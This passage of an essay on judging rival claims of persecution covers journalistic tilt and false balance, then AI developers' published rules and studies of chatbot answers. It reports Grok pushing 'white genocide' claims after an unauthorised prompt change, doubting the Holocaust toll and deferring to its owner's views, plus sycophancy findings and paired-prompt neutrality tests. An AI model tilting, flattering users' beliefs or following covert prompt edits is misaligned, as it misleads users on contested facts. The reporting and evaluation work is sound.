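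The formula also describes one kind of tilt exactly. Suppose a reporter publishes accusations against the Hill once she is 60% sure, but wants to be 95% sure before accusing the Valley. She is acting as if a false accusation against the Hill does 1.5 times as much harm as a true one does good, and a false accusation against the Valley does 19 times as much. She may defend each article separately, but over a year she will publish many more false accusations against the Hill than against the Valley.

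These arguments are strongest in the first hours of a story, when they justify saying that the facts are not yet known. They don't justify presenting two claims as equal after years of investigation have shown that they aren't.

### The case for stating conclusions

Withholding a correct verdict that people need also does harm, as correspondents who had covered Bosnia complained. Accepting a press freedom award in 2016, Christiane Amanpour described her position as "truthful, not neutral" and warned against false equivalence, moral or factual. Fact-checking can prevent false factual equivalence but not false moral equivalence, because moral comparisons also depend on values.

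Martin Bell denied that his "journalism of attachment" meant backing one side. But he also refused to be neutral between "the victim and the oppressor", and when both groups claim to be the victim, the dispute is over which of them is right.

Journalists took up the argument again in 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. In June the *New York Times* published an opinion article in which Senator Tom Cotton called for soldiers to put down riots. Many of the paper's staff protested, and the editor of its opinion pages resigned. Later that month Wesley Lowery, who had covered police killings for the *Washington Post*, argued in the *Times* that mostly white editors had long decided what counted as neutral. He wanted newsrooms to aim for "moral clarity" instead of the appearance of objectivity, for example by calling a politician's racist stereotypes racist and showing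 the evidence, rather than using a euphemism.

Tom Rosenstiel, who co-wrote a standard textbook on journalism, agreed that newsrooms had misunderstood objectivity. Objectivity began as a method for testing evidence, which reporters needed because they had biases. He warned that journalism would be lost if reporters came to think their opinions had more moral integrity than real inquiry. Martin Baron, Lowery's former editor, argued in 2023 that people expect objectivity from judges and doctors and should expect it from journalists. He also argued that objectivity had never required false balance.

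Lowery also wanted fairness and thorough reporting, so the two camps disagree mainly about when a newsroom may treat a moral question as closed. Cotton's article mixed factual claims with moral ones. He asserted that left-wing radicals had infiltrated the protest marches, and the *Times* later acknowledged in an editors' note that nobody had substantiated this. An editor who cut that sentence would be holding a factual claim to the evidence. Whether a president should use soldiers against rioters is partly a question of values, and 58% of voters in a Morning Consult poll that week supported using the military to help the police. An editor may decline to print an argument because she finds it immoral, but she is then taking a side on values rather than acting for the sake of accuracy.

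### A verdict before the evidence

On 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion killed many displaced Palestinians in the courtyard of the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. The health ministry, which Hamas runs, blamed an Israeli air strike. The *New York Times* led its website with "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say". A BBC correspondent said on air that, given the size of the blast, it was hard to see what it could be other than an Israeli strike. International media reported more than 500 dead, but that figure came from mistranslating a statement that had included the injured. Protests spread across the region, and Jordan cancelled a summit with President Joe Biden.

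By the next morning the evidence pointed away from an Israeli air strike. The crater was about a metre long and less than half a metre deep, and the surrounding buildings had little damage, which is hard to reconcile with a large bomb dropped from the air. Israel blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza. The United States, France, Britain and Canada agreed, citing their own intelligence. In November 2023 Human Rights Watch also called an Israeli air strike "highly unlikely". Its judgment carries more weight because it has often accused Israel of war crimes, while the four governments are Israel's allies.

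The *Times* published an editors' note on 23 October, admitting that its early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas and had not made clear that nobody could yet verify them. The BBC said its correspondent had been wrong to speculate. Although the *Times* headline included the words "Palestinians Say", readers could still reasonably take its prominence as a sign that the paper believed the claim.

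Some of the people correcting the error then made a similar one. An Israeli spokesman and several news organisations cited footage of a projectile breaking up in mid-air as proof that a Palestinian rocket had hit the hospital. The *Times* and *Le Monde* found that the footage showed something else. Forensic Architecture, a London research group that has investigated Israeli military conduct, rejects the misfire explanation and argues that every rocket in the suspected salvo burned out normally. A misfired rocket is still the better-supported explanation, but the cause is not settled. The death toll is also uncertain. The health ministry counted 471 dead, while American intelligence estimated between 100 and 300.

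### Choosing which claims to check

A fact-checker can favor one side even if all her verdicts are correct. Suppose spokesmen for the Hill and the Valley each make 100 claims, 20 of them false, and she checks 20 from each. She picks the Valley claims at random and finds about four false ones. She picks the Hill claims that sound suspicious and finds twelve false ones. Her readers will conclude that the Hill's spokesman is three times as dishonest as the Valley's.

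In 2011, Eric Ostermeier of the University of Minnesota analyzed a year of ratings by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. It had checked similar numbers of statements from each party, 191 by Republicans and 179 by Democrats, but had given one of its two lowest ratings to 39% of the Republican statements and 12% of the Democratic ones. Republicans may have said more false things that year, or PolitiFact may have picked their weaker claims or judged them more harshly. The ratings don't show which of these explains the gap, because PolitiFact's journalists chose statements for their news interest rather than sampling them at random.

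Comparing fact-checkers with each other tests only their verdicts. Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) found one real contradiction among 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, after allowing for differences between their rating scales. Chloe Lim (2018) found less agreement between PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two agreed fairly well on plain truths and falsehoods but much less often on statements in between, where many claims about persecution belong. They also checked the same statement only about one time in ten. Morgan Marietta and colleagues (2015) found that fact-checkers differed even over which questions to ask about disputed subjects such as racism.

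High agreement between fact-checkers suggests that their verdicts are accurate, but two organisations that both ignore the Valley's exaggerations can agree on every verdict and still mislead readers. A fact-checker can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which claims to check, such as every casualty figure that either spokesman gives at a press conference.

### Partisan sources treated as neutral

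In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl told a human rights caucus of the US Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them on the floor to die. The organisers gave only her first name, Nayirah. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story, and Amnesty International, which had collected similar accounts, reported that more than 300 babies had died this way.

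In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah, the girl who had testified that Iraqi soldiers took babies out of incubators, was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington. A public relations firm had helped prepare her testimony on behalf of a group funded by the Kuwaiti government. By then Amnesty had withdrawn its figure for the incubator deaths, because its investigators found no reliable evidence for it once they could enter Kuwait. Iraqi forces did kill and torture many Kuwaitis, so the general claim of persecution was true even though its most famous evidence was unreliable. If the audience had known who Nayirah's father was, they could still have believed her, but they would have had a reason to ask for confirmation.

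Partisan sources are easier to recognise when each side has one. Two advocacy groups have published opposing reports about Wikipedia's coverage of Israel and the Palestinians. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) says in *Damage Done* that biased edits still shape the encyclopedia and that nobody has reviewed the work of editors Wikipedia banned. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) says the site has faced twenty years of attacks, and lists the ADL among the organisations it accuses of intimidating editors. Both groups may have found real misconduct, and Ida B. Wells showed that a campaigner's evidence can be better than a newspaper's. But a writer who called the ADL "a watchdog" and Tech for Palestine "activists", or the other way round, would be taking a side.

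### A contested label stated as fact

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed more than 1,100 people in Israel, most of them civilians, and abducted 251. By November 2026, the recorded death toll in Gaza from the war that followed had passed 74,000, including fighters. Many Israelis see the attack as part of a long history of people killing Jews for being Jews. Many Palestinians say Israel is committing genocide.

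The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A death toll alone therefore can't show whether genocide occurred.

In September 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, with the required intent. The UN Human Rights Council appointed the commission, whose members work independently and do not speak for the UN as a whole. Israel, which had refused to cooperate with the commission, called the report distorted and false. It says it is defending itself and that its aims have been to destroy Hamas and free the hostages. The commission needed only reasonable grounds for its findings, a lower standard than that of the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides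 disputes between states. That court requires fully convincing evidence of genocide.

South Africa accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice in December 2023. When the court ordered Israel in January 2024 to prevent genocidal acts, many news reports said it had found the accusation plausible. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later explained that the court had decided only that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide.

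South Africa's case against Israel at the ICJ is still years from a decision. Israel filed its defence on 12 March 2026 and calls the case "propaganda", according to The Citizen, a South African newspaper. In a Times of Israel blog, Nowosenetz quotes a member of Israel's legal team who considers the allegations "wholly unfounded". According to the South African Presidency's *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026*, South Africa has until November 2027 to reply and Israel has until May 2029 to respond. The Jerusalem Post expects no further hearings before late 2029.

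On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. The vote was 9 to 6, according to The Rio Times' *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (2026). Velez (2026), in *Myanmar*, reports that the judges found only one reasonable inference from the evidence, which was an intent to destroy at least part of the group. Legal experts in The Straits Times' *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (2026) think the ruling helps South Africa's case against Israel because it accepts that genocidal intent can coexist with a military objective. If they are right, Israel can't answer the charge simply by showing that it was fighting Hamas, though South Africa still has to prove the intent. Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, agrees that the legal case is now stronger but suspects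 that the court may be more cautious with Israel. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

Wikipedia's volunteers had to choose words while all this was unresolved. The Signpost's *In focus* recounts that the article began in December 2023 under a title starting "Allegations of genocide". Editors later renamed it "Gaza genocide", and its opening later described Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" without attributing the claim to anyone. On 28 October 2025 an editor locked the page after a series of disputes. Al Jazeera corrected its article *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025), an earlier version of which attributed the lock to Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder.

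A few days later, Wales argued on the article's discussion page that the opening broke the neutrality policy because the claim was "highly contested", according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025). In December he told GZERO Media that taking a side would require "nearly unanimity". Editors who defended the opening replied that, under the site's due-weight rule, specialists' published work should count for more than government denials. A year later the article still stated the label as fact.

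Wales has a good point about attribution, because a reader of that opening wouldn't learn that the court has not yet ruled. But his threshold of near-unanimity is too high. Turkey still denies the Armenian genocide, and under Wales's rule a government with enough allies could keep almost any finding out of the encyclopedia. The editors are right to prefer specialists, though specialist opinion is hard to measure. In August 2025 the International Association of Genocide Scholars passed a resolution calling Israel's conduct genocide with 86% of the votes, but only about 28% of its members voted.

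A UN inquiry and a growing number of specialists consider Israel's conduct genocide, Israel and some scholars reject this, and no international court has decided. The evidence doesn't yet support treating either the label or its denial as settled. The wording matters beyond Wikipedia because AI chatbots get a large share of their information from it, as Semafor notes.

### The BBC memo

In November 2025, the *Daily Telegraph* published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee. He accused the broadcaster of bias on subjects including Donald Trump, transgender issues and, in its Arabic service, the war in Gaza.

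The best-documented complaint concerned a documentary that joined two passages, spoken about 50 minutes apart, from Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, the day his supporters stormed the US Capitol. The edit made him seem to urge violence directly. He did tell the crowd to "fight like hell", but the programme left out that he had also told them to march peacefully. Its makers could have argued from the unaltered speech that he encouraged the riot, but people who are confident of a conclusion are often less careful with the evidence for it.

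The BBC apologised, and its director-general and head of news resigned. Trump sued for $10 billion. Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 a federal judge in Florida dismissed his claim about unfair business practices and let his defamation claim proceed, but did not rule on its merits.

Prescott's wider charge is harder to prove. His examples mostly ran in one direction, but a list of errors has the same selection problem as a list of fact-checks. He told a parliamentary committee that he didn't think the BBC was institutionally biased. The Centre for Media Monitoring, which the Muslim Council of Britain founded, concluded in June 2025 that the BBC favoured Israel, partly because it gave each Israeli death 33 times as much coverage as each Palestinian death. That comparison is also weak evidence of bias, since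 a sudden attack normally gets more coverage per death than a long war. To establish which way the BBC leans, a study would have to sample its output without hand-picking examples.

### Signs of tilt

A swap test can expose tilt in a whole verdict as well as in a rule for classifying attacks. The writer imagines that all the evidence about each group applied to the other, and asks whether she would still judge that evidence the same way. The finding that Serb forces pursued ethnic cleansing as a policy passes, because Bosniak forces with the same record would deserve the same description. The first headlines about the Al-Ahli hospital probably fail, because if the Israeli army had announced within minutes that a Palestinian rocket had killed hundreds, editors would very likely have waited for confirmation before leading with it.

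Real cases test for partisan tilt better than imagined ones, because people overestimate how fair they would have been. The US government called the attacks on the Rohingya genocide in 2022, four years before the court did. Anyone who accepted that label then but insists on a court ruling before applying it to Gaza needs to point to a relevant difference in the evidence. The commission that accused Israel of genocide had also found, in June 2024, that Palestinian armed groups committed war crimes on 7 October. A writer who treats the commission as authoritative only when it finds against Israel, or only when it finds against Palestinian armed groups, is showing partisan tilt.

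The test can't detect a bad rule that someone applies evenly, such as reporting only what the police confirm when every officer comes from the Hill. To find that kind of tilt, an editor has to ask whom the rule leaves out.

A writer also shows partisan tilt when she stretches a finding too far, for example by going from the higher death rate among Bosniak civilians to the suggestion that no Serb was a victim. She is less likely to be partisan if she includes facts that help the other side and can say what evidence would change her mind. In the Valley, that evidence might be a fire inspector's report showing that most of the 300 fires began at the fuel depot.

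## What are AI assistants told to do, and how do they answer?

A Valley resident who asks an AI assistant about the fires is relying on rules its developer wrote. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok) have published some of their rules, and since 2025 the US government has set conditions for the models it buys. None of these rules deals specifically with rival claims of persecution, so an assistant has to work from general guidance about facts, values and controversy.

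### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of how Claude should behave. It aims for people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair and trustworthy. It says that on politically sensitive topics, Claude should be accurate and comprehensive, use neutral rather than loaded terms where possible, and try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

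The word "rightly" matters because of the hostile media effect, in which partisans tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against their side. An assistant that aims to deserve both camps' trust, whether or not they give it, can still give the Valley resident an answer she dislikes.

The constitution's rules on honesty are more useful for persecution claims than its rules on politics. Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when this puts it at odds with a government body. That would matter if all the police who investigated the fires came from the Hill. Claude should also avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. "Both communities lost homes" is true when one lost 300 and the other 20, but it would break this rule as a complete answer. Askell and colleagues also call deliberately vague answers to avoid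 controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treat them as a breach of honesty.

The word "consensus" is the weak point, because Anthropic doesn't specify whose agreement counts. The two communities will probably never agree about the fires. If their disagreement means Claude must give several perspectives, the side with the weaker case can get its account into every answer by refusing to concede. If agreement among competent investigators settles a factual point, Claude can report what they found. The honesty rules favour relying on investigators, but Anthropic also asks Claude in the constitution to "err on the side of providing balanced information" about politics, which could lead a cautious model to present both accounts as equals.

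### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, sorts questions by type (OpenAI, 2025). On factual questions, ChatGPT should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should give context without taking a stance, but should clearly condemn fundamental violations of human rights. When a topic has several perspectives, it should give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". When there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality".

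The question "Which community is really persecuted?" is partly factual and partly moral. A model may treat it all as moral and decline to take a stance even on how many houses burned, or treat it all as factual and state as fact that losing a language is worse than losing ten lives, which is a moral judgment. The model can avoid both mistakes by splitting the question into its parts, but OpenAI's rule doesn't tell it to.

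A widely accepted view can also conflict with the evidence, as the accepted explanation of lynching did when Ida B. Wells challenged it. The Spec doesn't state whether acceptance or evidence should take priority.

The exception for human rights gives little help with disputed claims of persecution. OpenAI's examples are whether genocide is justified and whether slavery should be legal, but spokesmen in modern conflicts rarely defend persecution and instead deny that their own side committed it. A model can condemn genocide in every answer and still have no guidance on whether a particular massacre was genocide. OpenAI's example of a question that calls for a plain answer, whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, doesn't help with that either.

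OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since then, adding protections for teenagers in December 2025 and publishing a broader rewrite on 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganised the guidance around underlying values to help models exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The five values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the update also drops most rules about style. The phrases quoted above may therefore have changed, but the approach probably hasn't. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the rewrite with the previous text and found them philosophically and practically similar. His main complaint is that many of the new examples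 have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

### xAI's prompts and the American order

xAI has published Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, since May 2025. An early one told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. By July, xAI had added instructions to find sources representing all parties, to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

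"Well substantiated" is a good standard, and it would be even-handed if it applied to every claim. But xAI encouraged only politically incorrect claims, which steered Grok toward one kind of conclusion. The media instruction was similarly flawed because xAI warned Grok about reporters' viewpoints but not about those of a government or a militia. In many conflicts, reporters are the only outsiders who have talked to witnesses. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness that same month, after Grok had posted praise of Hitler.

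The US government's rules apply only to language models that federal agencies buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to hold these models to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into contracts, obtain documentation from vendors, and give users a way to report answers that violate them.

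These two principles come close to the distinction between factual calibration and viewpoint neutrality. But the only example of an ideological dogma that the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the American left, so its idea of neutrality is a little one-sided. The order also doesn't say who decides whether a statement is a fact or a partisan judgment. Two months before signing it, Trump said that a genocide of white farmers was under way in South Africa. An answer stating that the records don't support this would meet the truth-seeking principle, but a federal employee who agreed with Trump could report it as biased.

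### The rules applied to the six parts

The four sets of rules have much the same gaps.

| Part of the claim | What the rules ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred | Accuracy, with uncertainty acknowledged | Whose records to trust when each side keeps its own |
| How much | Accuracy | Which population and period to use |
| Who did it | Accuracy | How sure to be before accusing a community |
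| Targeting | Accuracy | How to infer a motive that nobody has stated |
| Comparison | No stance on moral questions, or several perspectives | Where the countable losses end and the value judgment begins |
| Label | Neutral wording | Which definition applies, and when avoiding the word misleads |

In the last row, neutral wording can make an answer less accurate. Because "persecution" is a loaded term, a model might replace it with "tensions" or "violence affecting both communities". In an answer about Radovan Karadžić, whom a court convicted of persecution, these milder terms would be less accurate. The model can instead attribute the term "persecution" and define it, but it has to infer this from the honesty rules.

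Businesses that build products on these models can change many of the defaults. Anthropic lets them turn off balanced perspectives, for example in an app for debate practice, but they can't make Claude give users false information that could deceive them. OpenAI gives the example of a product whose maker tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and admits that the product's users may not know about the instruction. A Valley campaign group could therefore run a chatbot that argues only the Valley's case, and some visitors would take it for a neutral assistant. The American order is stricter on this point because it requires built-in judgments to be visible.

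### How closely do models follow such rules?

Developers write these documents as statements of intent. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as their document describes. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports how the company's own models performed in 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, also an OpenAI model, graded each response from 1 to 7, and 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

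Those figures are weak evidence of how assistants handle persecution claims. There are fewer than three conversations per clause, and Guo and Wolfe chose simple everyday situations over adversarial ones. One tests whether a bot limited to one haiku per reply keeps to that limit when a user asks for three. The model that did the grading also got the top score, although the researchers checked its grading instructions against human judgments. They advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they didn't weight the tests by importance or by how often such questions come up.

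Evidence of how AI assistants answer questions about real conflicts comes mostly from incidents and outside studies. The assistants fail in three ways: they lean towards one side, present a false balance, or agree with whoever is asking.

### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok answered questions on X about matters such as a baseball player's pay with replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. In some replies, it described the claim as debated and gave arguments from each side. In others, it wrote that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real.

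A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, because models can make them up, but xAI confirmed the main point the next day, saying that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

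This was tilt because Grok kept raising one group's grievance with people who had asked about something else, and it would have been tilt even if every sentence had been accurate. The milder replies also showed false balance, because they treated the claim of genocide as an open debate when neither the police figures nor the farmers' union's own count supports it. A reader who saw only those replies might have thought Grok was being careful.

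Later that week, Grok told a user it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political purposes. It later blamed a programming error. According to its published prompt, xAI was instructing Grok to be extremely sceptical at the time, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that caused the reply. The figure is based on several independent sources that agree, including Nazi records and censuses from before and after the war, so a general suspicion of numbers is no reason to doubt it.

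A model can also favor one side without anyone telling it to. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for posts on the subject by Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and answered "Israel". According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinion, so it looked for the opinions of the company or its owner. xAI changed the prompt to prevent this. The one-word format made a bad answer almost unavoidable, since one word can't separate facts about who suffered what from a choice of side.

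Accusations of bias need the same checking as the answers they concern. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, has complained about how chatbots answer questions on political violence. Counts of such violence differ by measure and period, so an answer that calls either the right or the left more violent without giving the measure is biased.

### Russian claims as one viewpoint among others

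The clearest evidence of false balance comes from questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Google Bard and Perplexity in *Stochastic lies* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2024). They wrote 28 questions based on common Russian disinformation and asked each one in English, Russian and Ukrainian. They repeated the questions, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and compared the answers with a subject expert's.

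Depending on the chatbot, between 27% and 44% of the answers didn't match the expert's. Many of those that mentioned the Russian government's position presented it as a viewpoint without adding that the evidence contradicted it. Identical questions sometimes produced opposite answers, so whether a user got the correction depended partly on chance.

One of the Russian claims was that Ukraine had committed genocide against Russian speakers in the Donbas, the eastern region where fighting began in 2014. This claim shows why it helps to split a claim of persecution into parts. United Nations monitors recorded about 3,400 civilian deaths on both sides of the front line from 2014 to the end of 2021, only 25 of them in 2021. People in the Donbas had therefore suffered real harm, and Ukrainian shelling had caused some of it. The record doesn't show an attempt to destroy a group. An answer of the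 form "Russia alleges genocide and Ukraine denies it" leaves out both the real harm and the lack of support for the genocide label.

The percentages are mostly out of date, because Makhortykh and colleagues collected the answers in 2023 and Microsoft and Google have since replaced the models behind two of the three products. The comparison also depends on one expert's judgment, which matters little for plainly false claims but more for disputed ones such as the number of Russian soldiers killed. Developers still have good reason to test for the behavior the study documents, because current rules about "multiple perspectives" could encourage it.

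### Answers that change with the language

The two sides in a conflict often speak different languages, so a model whose answers vary by language may give each side a different account. Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. They repeatedly asked it in Hebrew and Arabic how many people had died in particular Israeli air strikes, and in Turkish and Kurdish about Turkish ones. The estimates were about 34% lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the group under attack. Some answers also denied that an attack had happened, which widened the gap.

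The users in this test had expressed no opinion for the model to agree with. Its answers more likely differed because it had learned from texts in each language that reported different numbers. The effect on the public would be much the same as if it had flattered both sides. Israelis and Palestinians could each check the death toll with an apparently neutral source and end up disagreeing more.

The language of a question still affects political answers, even though GPT-3.5 is long obsolete and newer models can search for reports before answering. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, gender and democracy. For each combination, they had the model write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They then trained a simple classifier to tell that model's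 "for" and "against" passages apart, and used it to measure where the neutral passages fell between them.

A model's neutral passages on immigration often fell at different points in Greek and in English. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, the topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. The shift between languages depended on the topic, so no language was consistently more conservative than another. Language mattered most for democracy and gender and least for renewable energy.

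These percentages should be read with care because the systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute it to the wording of the prompts, which is partly right, but their prompts also varied the genre and the aspect of the topic. A news article about one aspect of climate policy would be expected to differ from another kind of text about a different aspect. The figure does show that one answer is a poor guide to how a model usually treats a subject.

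The language pattern was similar across models. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61, so a user can't expect to escape the effect by switching assistants. This may be because developers train on much the same texts, or because all the models received the same translated prompts. A phrase that was slightly stronger in Greek, for example, would have shifted all their answers in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

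The study measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that placed its neutral passage exactly midway between the two sides in all 16 languages would score perfectly, even on a question where one side was wrong. Most of the topics were also matters of policy, not claims about who had attacked whom. A study by Li and colleagues (2024), which Amayuelas and colleagues cite, has a subject closer to ethnic conflict. It found that models' multiple-choice answers about who owns a disputed territory could change with the language of the question.

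### Answers that follow the user

People rarely ask about persecution in neutral terms. A Valley resident may type, "Why is the Hill getting away with exterminating us?" She takes for granted who set the fires, why, and what to call it. Under the 2025 Model Spec, the facts in the answer shouldn't depend on how she phrases the question. To comply, an assistant has to give her the same figures it would give anyone and point out which of her assumptions the evidence doesn't support.

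In October 2025, OpenAI tested how its own models respond to politically charged wording. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with versions ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. The models stayed close to objective when the wording was neutral or slightly slanted but did worse when it was emotionally charged, and charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. Although OpenAI was evaluating its own product, it had little reason to invent such a flaw. The results suggest that assistants are least reliable with users who feel most strongly, as people who believe they are being persecuted usually do.

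Users can also influence an answer by revealing things about themselves. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with the user. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave models short biographies of invented users, some liberal and some conservative, followed by a political question. Larger models were more likely to give the answer that suited the biography. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) traced part of the problem to training, in which developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers. People tend to prefer answers that match their own views. Newer models have had the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too sycophantic.

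The most relevant recent evidence comes from personal conflicts. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when those actions involved deception or harm to someone else. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, those who talked to an agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Nobody has shown that this holds for ethnic conflicts, where users bring a shared history as well as a personal grievance. But the situation is similar, because the model gets one party's account and the other party isn't there to object.

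Agreeing with the user differs from tilt because it favours no side overall. The same assistant might tell a Valley resident that the Valley is the persecuted community and a Hill resident that the Hill is. A reviewer who compared the two conversations for warmth and helpfulness might think the assistant treated both users fairly. To find the contradiction, the reviewer would have to compare the factual statements, such as how many houses burned and who set the fires.

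An assistant can still adapt its answer to the person asking. The Model Spec allows it to acknowledge why someone might hold a view, provided it doesn't change its own position merely to agree. Askell and colleagues discuss a person whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have helped, but it can emphasise that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were. A woman who has lost her home can reasonably expect sympathy before statistics. If she then asks whether the Hill's people burned it down, and the inspector traced the fire to the fuel depot, the assistant should tell her what the inspector found, and it should tell a Hill resident the same.

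## What do tests of political neutrality reward?

AI developers and outside researchers test assistants for unequal treatment and publish scores. These tests weren't designed for rival claims of persecution. Most of them measure how similar two answers are or how fair an answer seems, so an assistant can score well and still mislead the Valley resident about the fires.

### Mirrored requests

In a *paired prompts* test, researchers give a model mirrored requests from opposing sides and compare its answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican health care policies. The prompts include requests for persuasive essays, assessments of the evidence and funny stories.

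Another model then grades the answers on three measures. *Even-handedness* is whether the answers for both sides have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so a model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would do badly. A one-sided essay can still count as even-handed if the essay for the other side is just as one-sided. *Opposing perspectives* is whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments, and the third measure is *refusals*.

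In November 2025, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but only in 46% of its answers. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. To check its grades, Anthropic had two other models grade some of the same pairs. Sonnet's grades matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% of them and those of Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The grading is therefore consistent, but two models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

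According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, when grading pairs of answers, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was just a statement that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, while Claude failed such pairs. Whether a vague answer counts as even-handed therefore depends partly on which model grades it.

Scores have since risen close to the maximum. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, against 94.9% for its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and for arguments meant to persuade the user.

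Three newer Claude models scored 99% for even-handedness in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, which is machine-run, also tested two of them on 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, and a grader from outside Anthropic passed each model on at least 34. These results are encouraging but imprecise, because even 36 passes out of 36 would be compatible with a true pass rate of about 90%.

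### When one of the mirrored claims is false

Suppose the Valley and the Hill have similar populations, and reliable records show that arsonists burned 300 Valley homes and 20 Hill homes. A tester asks for one essay arguing that the Valley lost more homes to arson and another arguing that the Hill did. An accurate assistant writes the first essay and cites the records. For the second, it explains that the records show the opposite and offers to argue a claim the Hill can support, such as that the police neglected its 20 fires.

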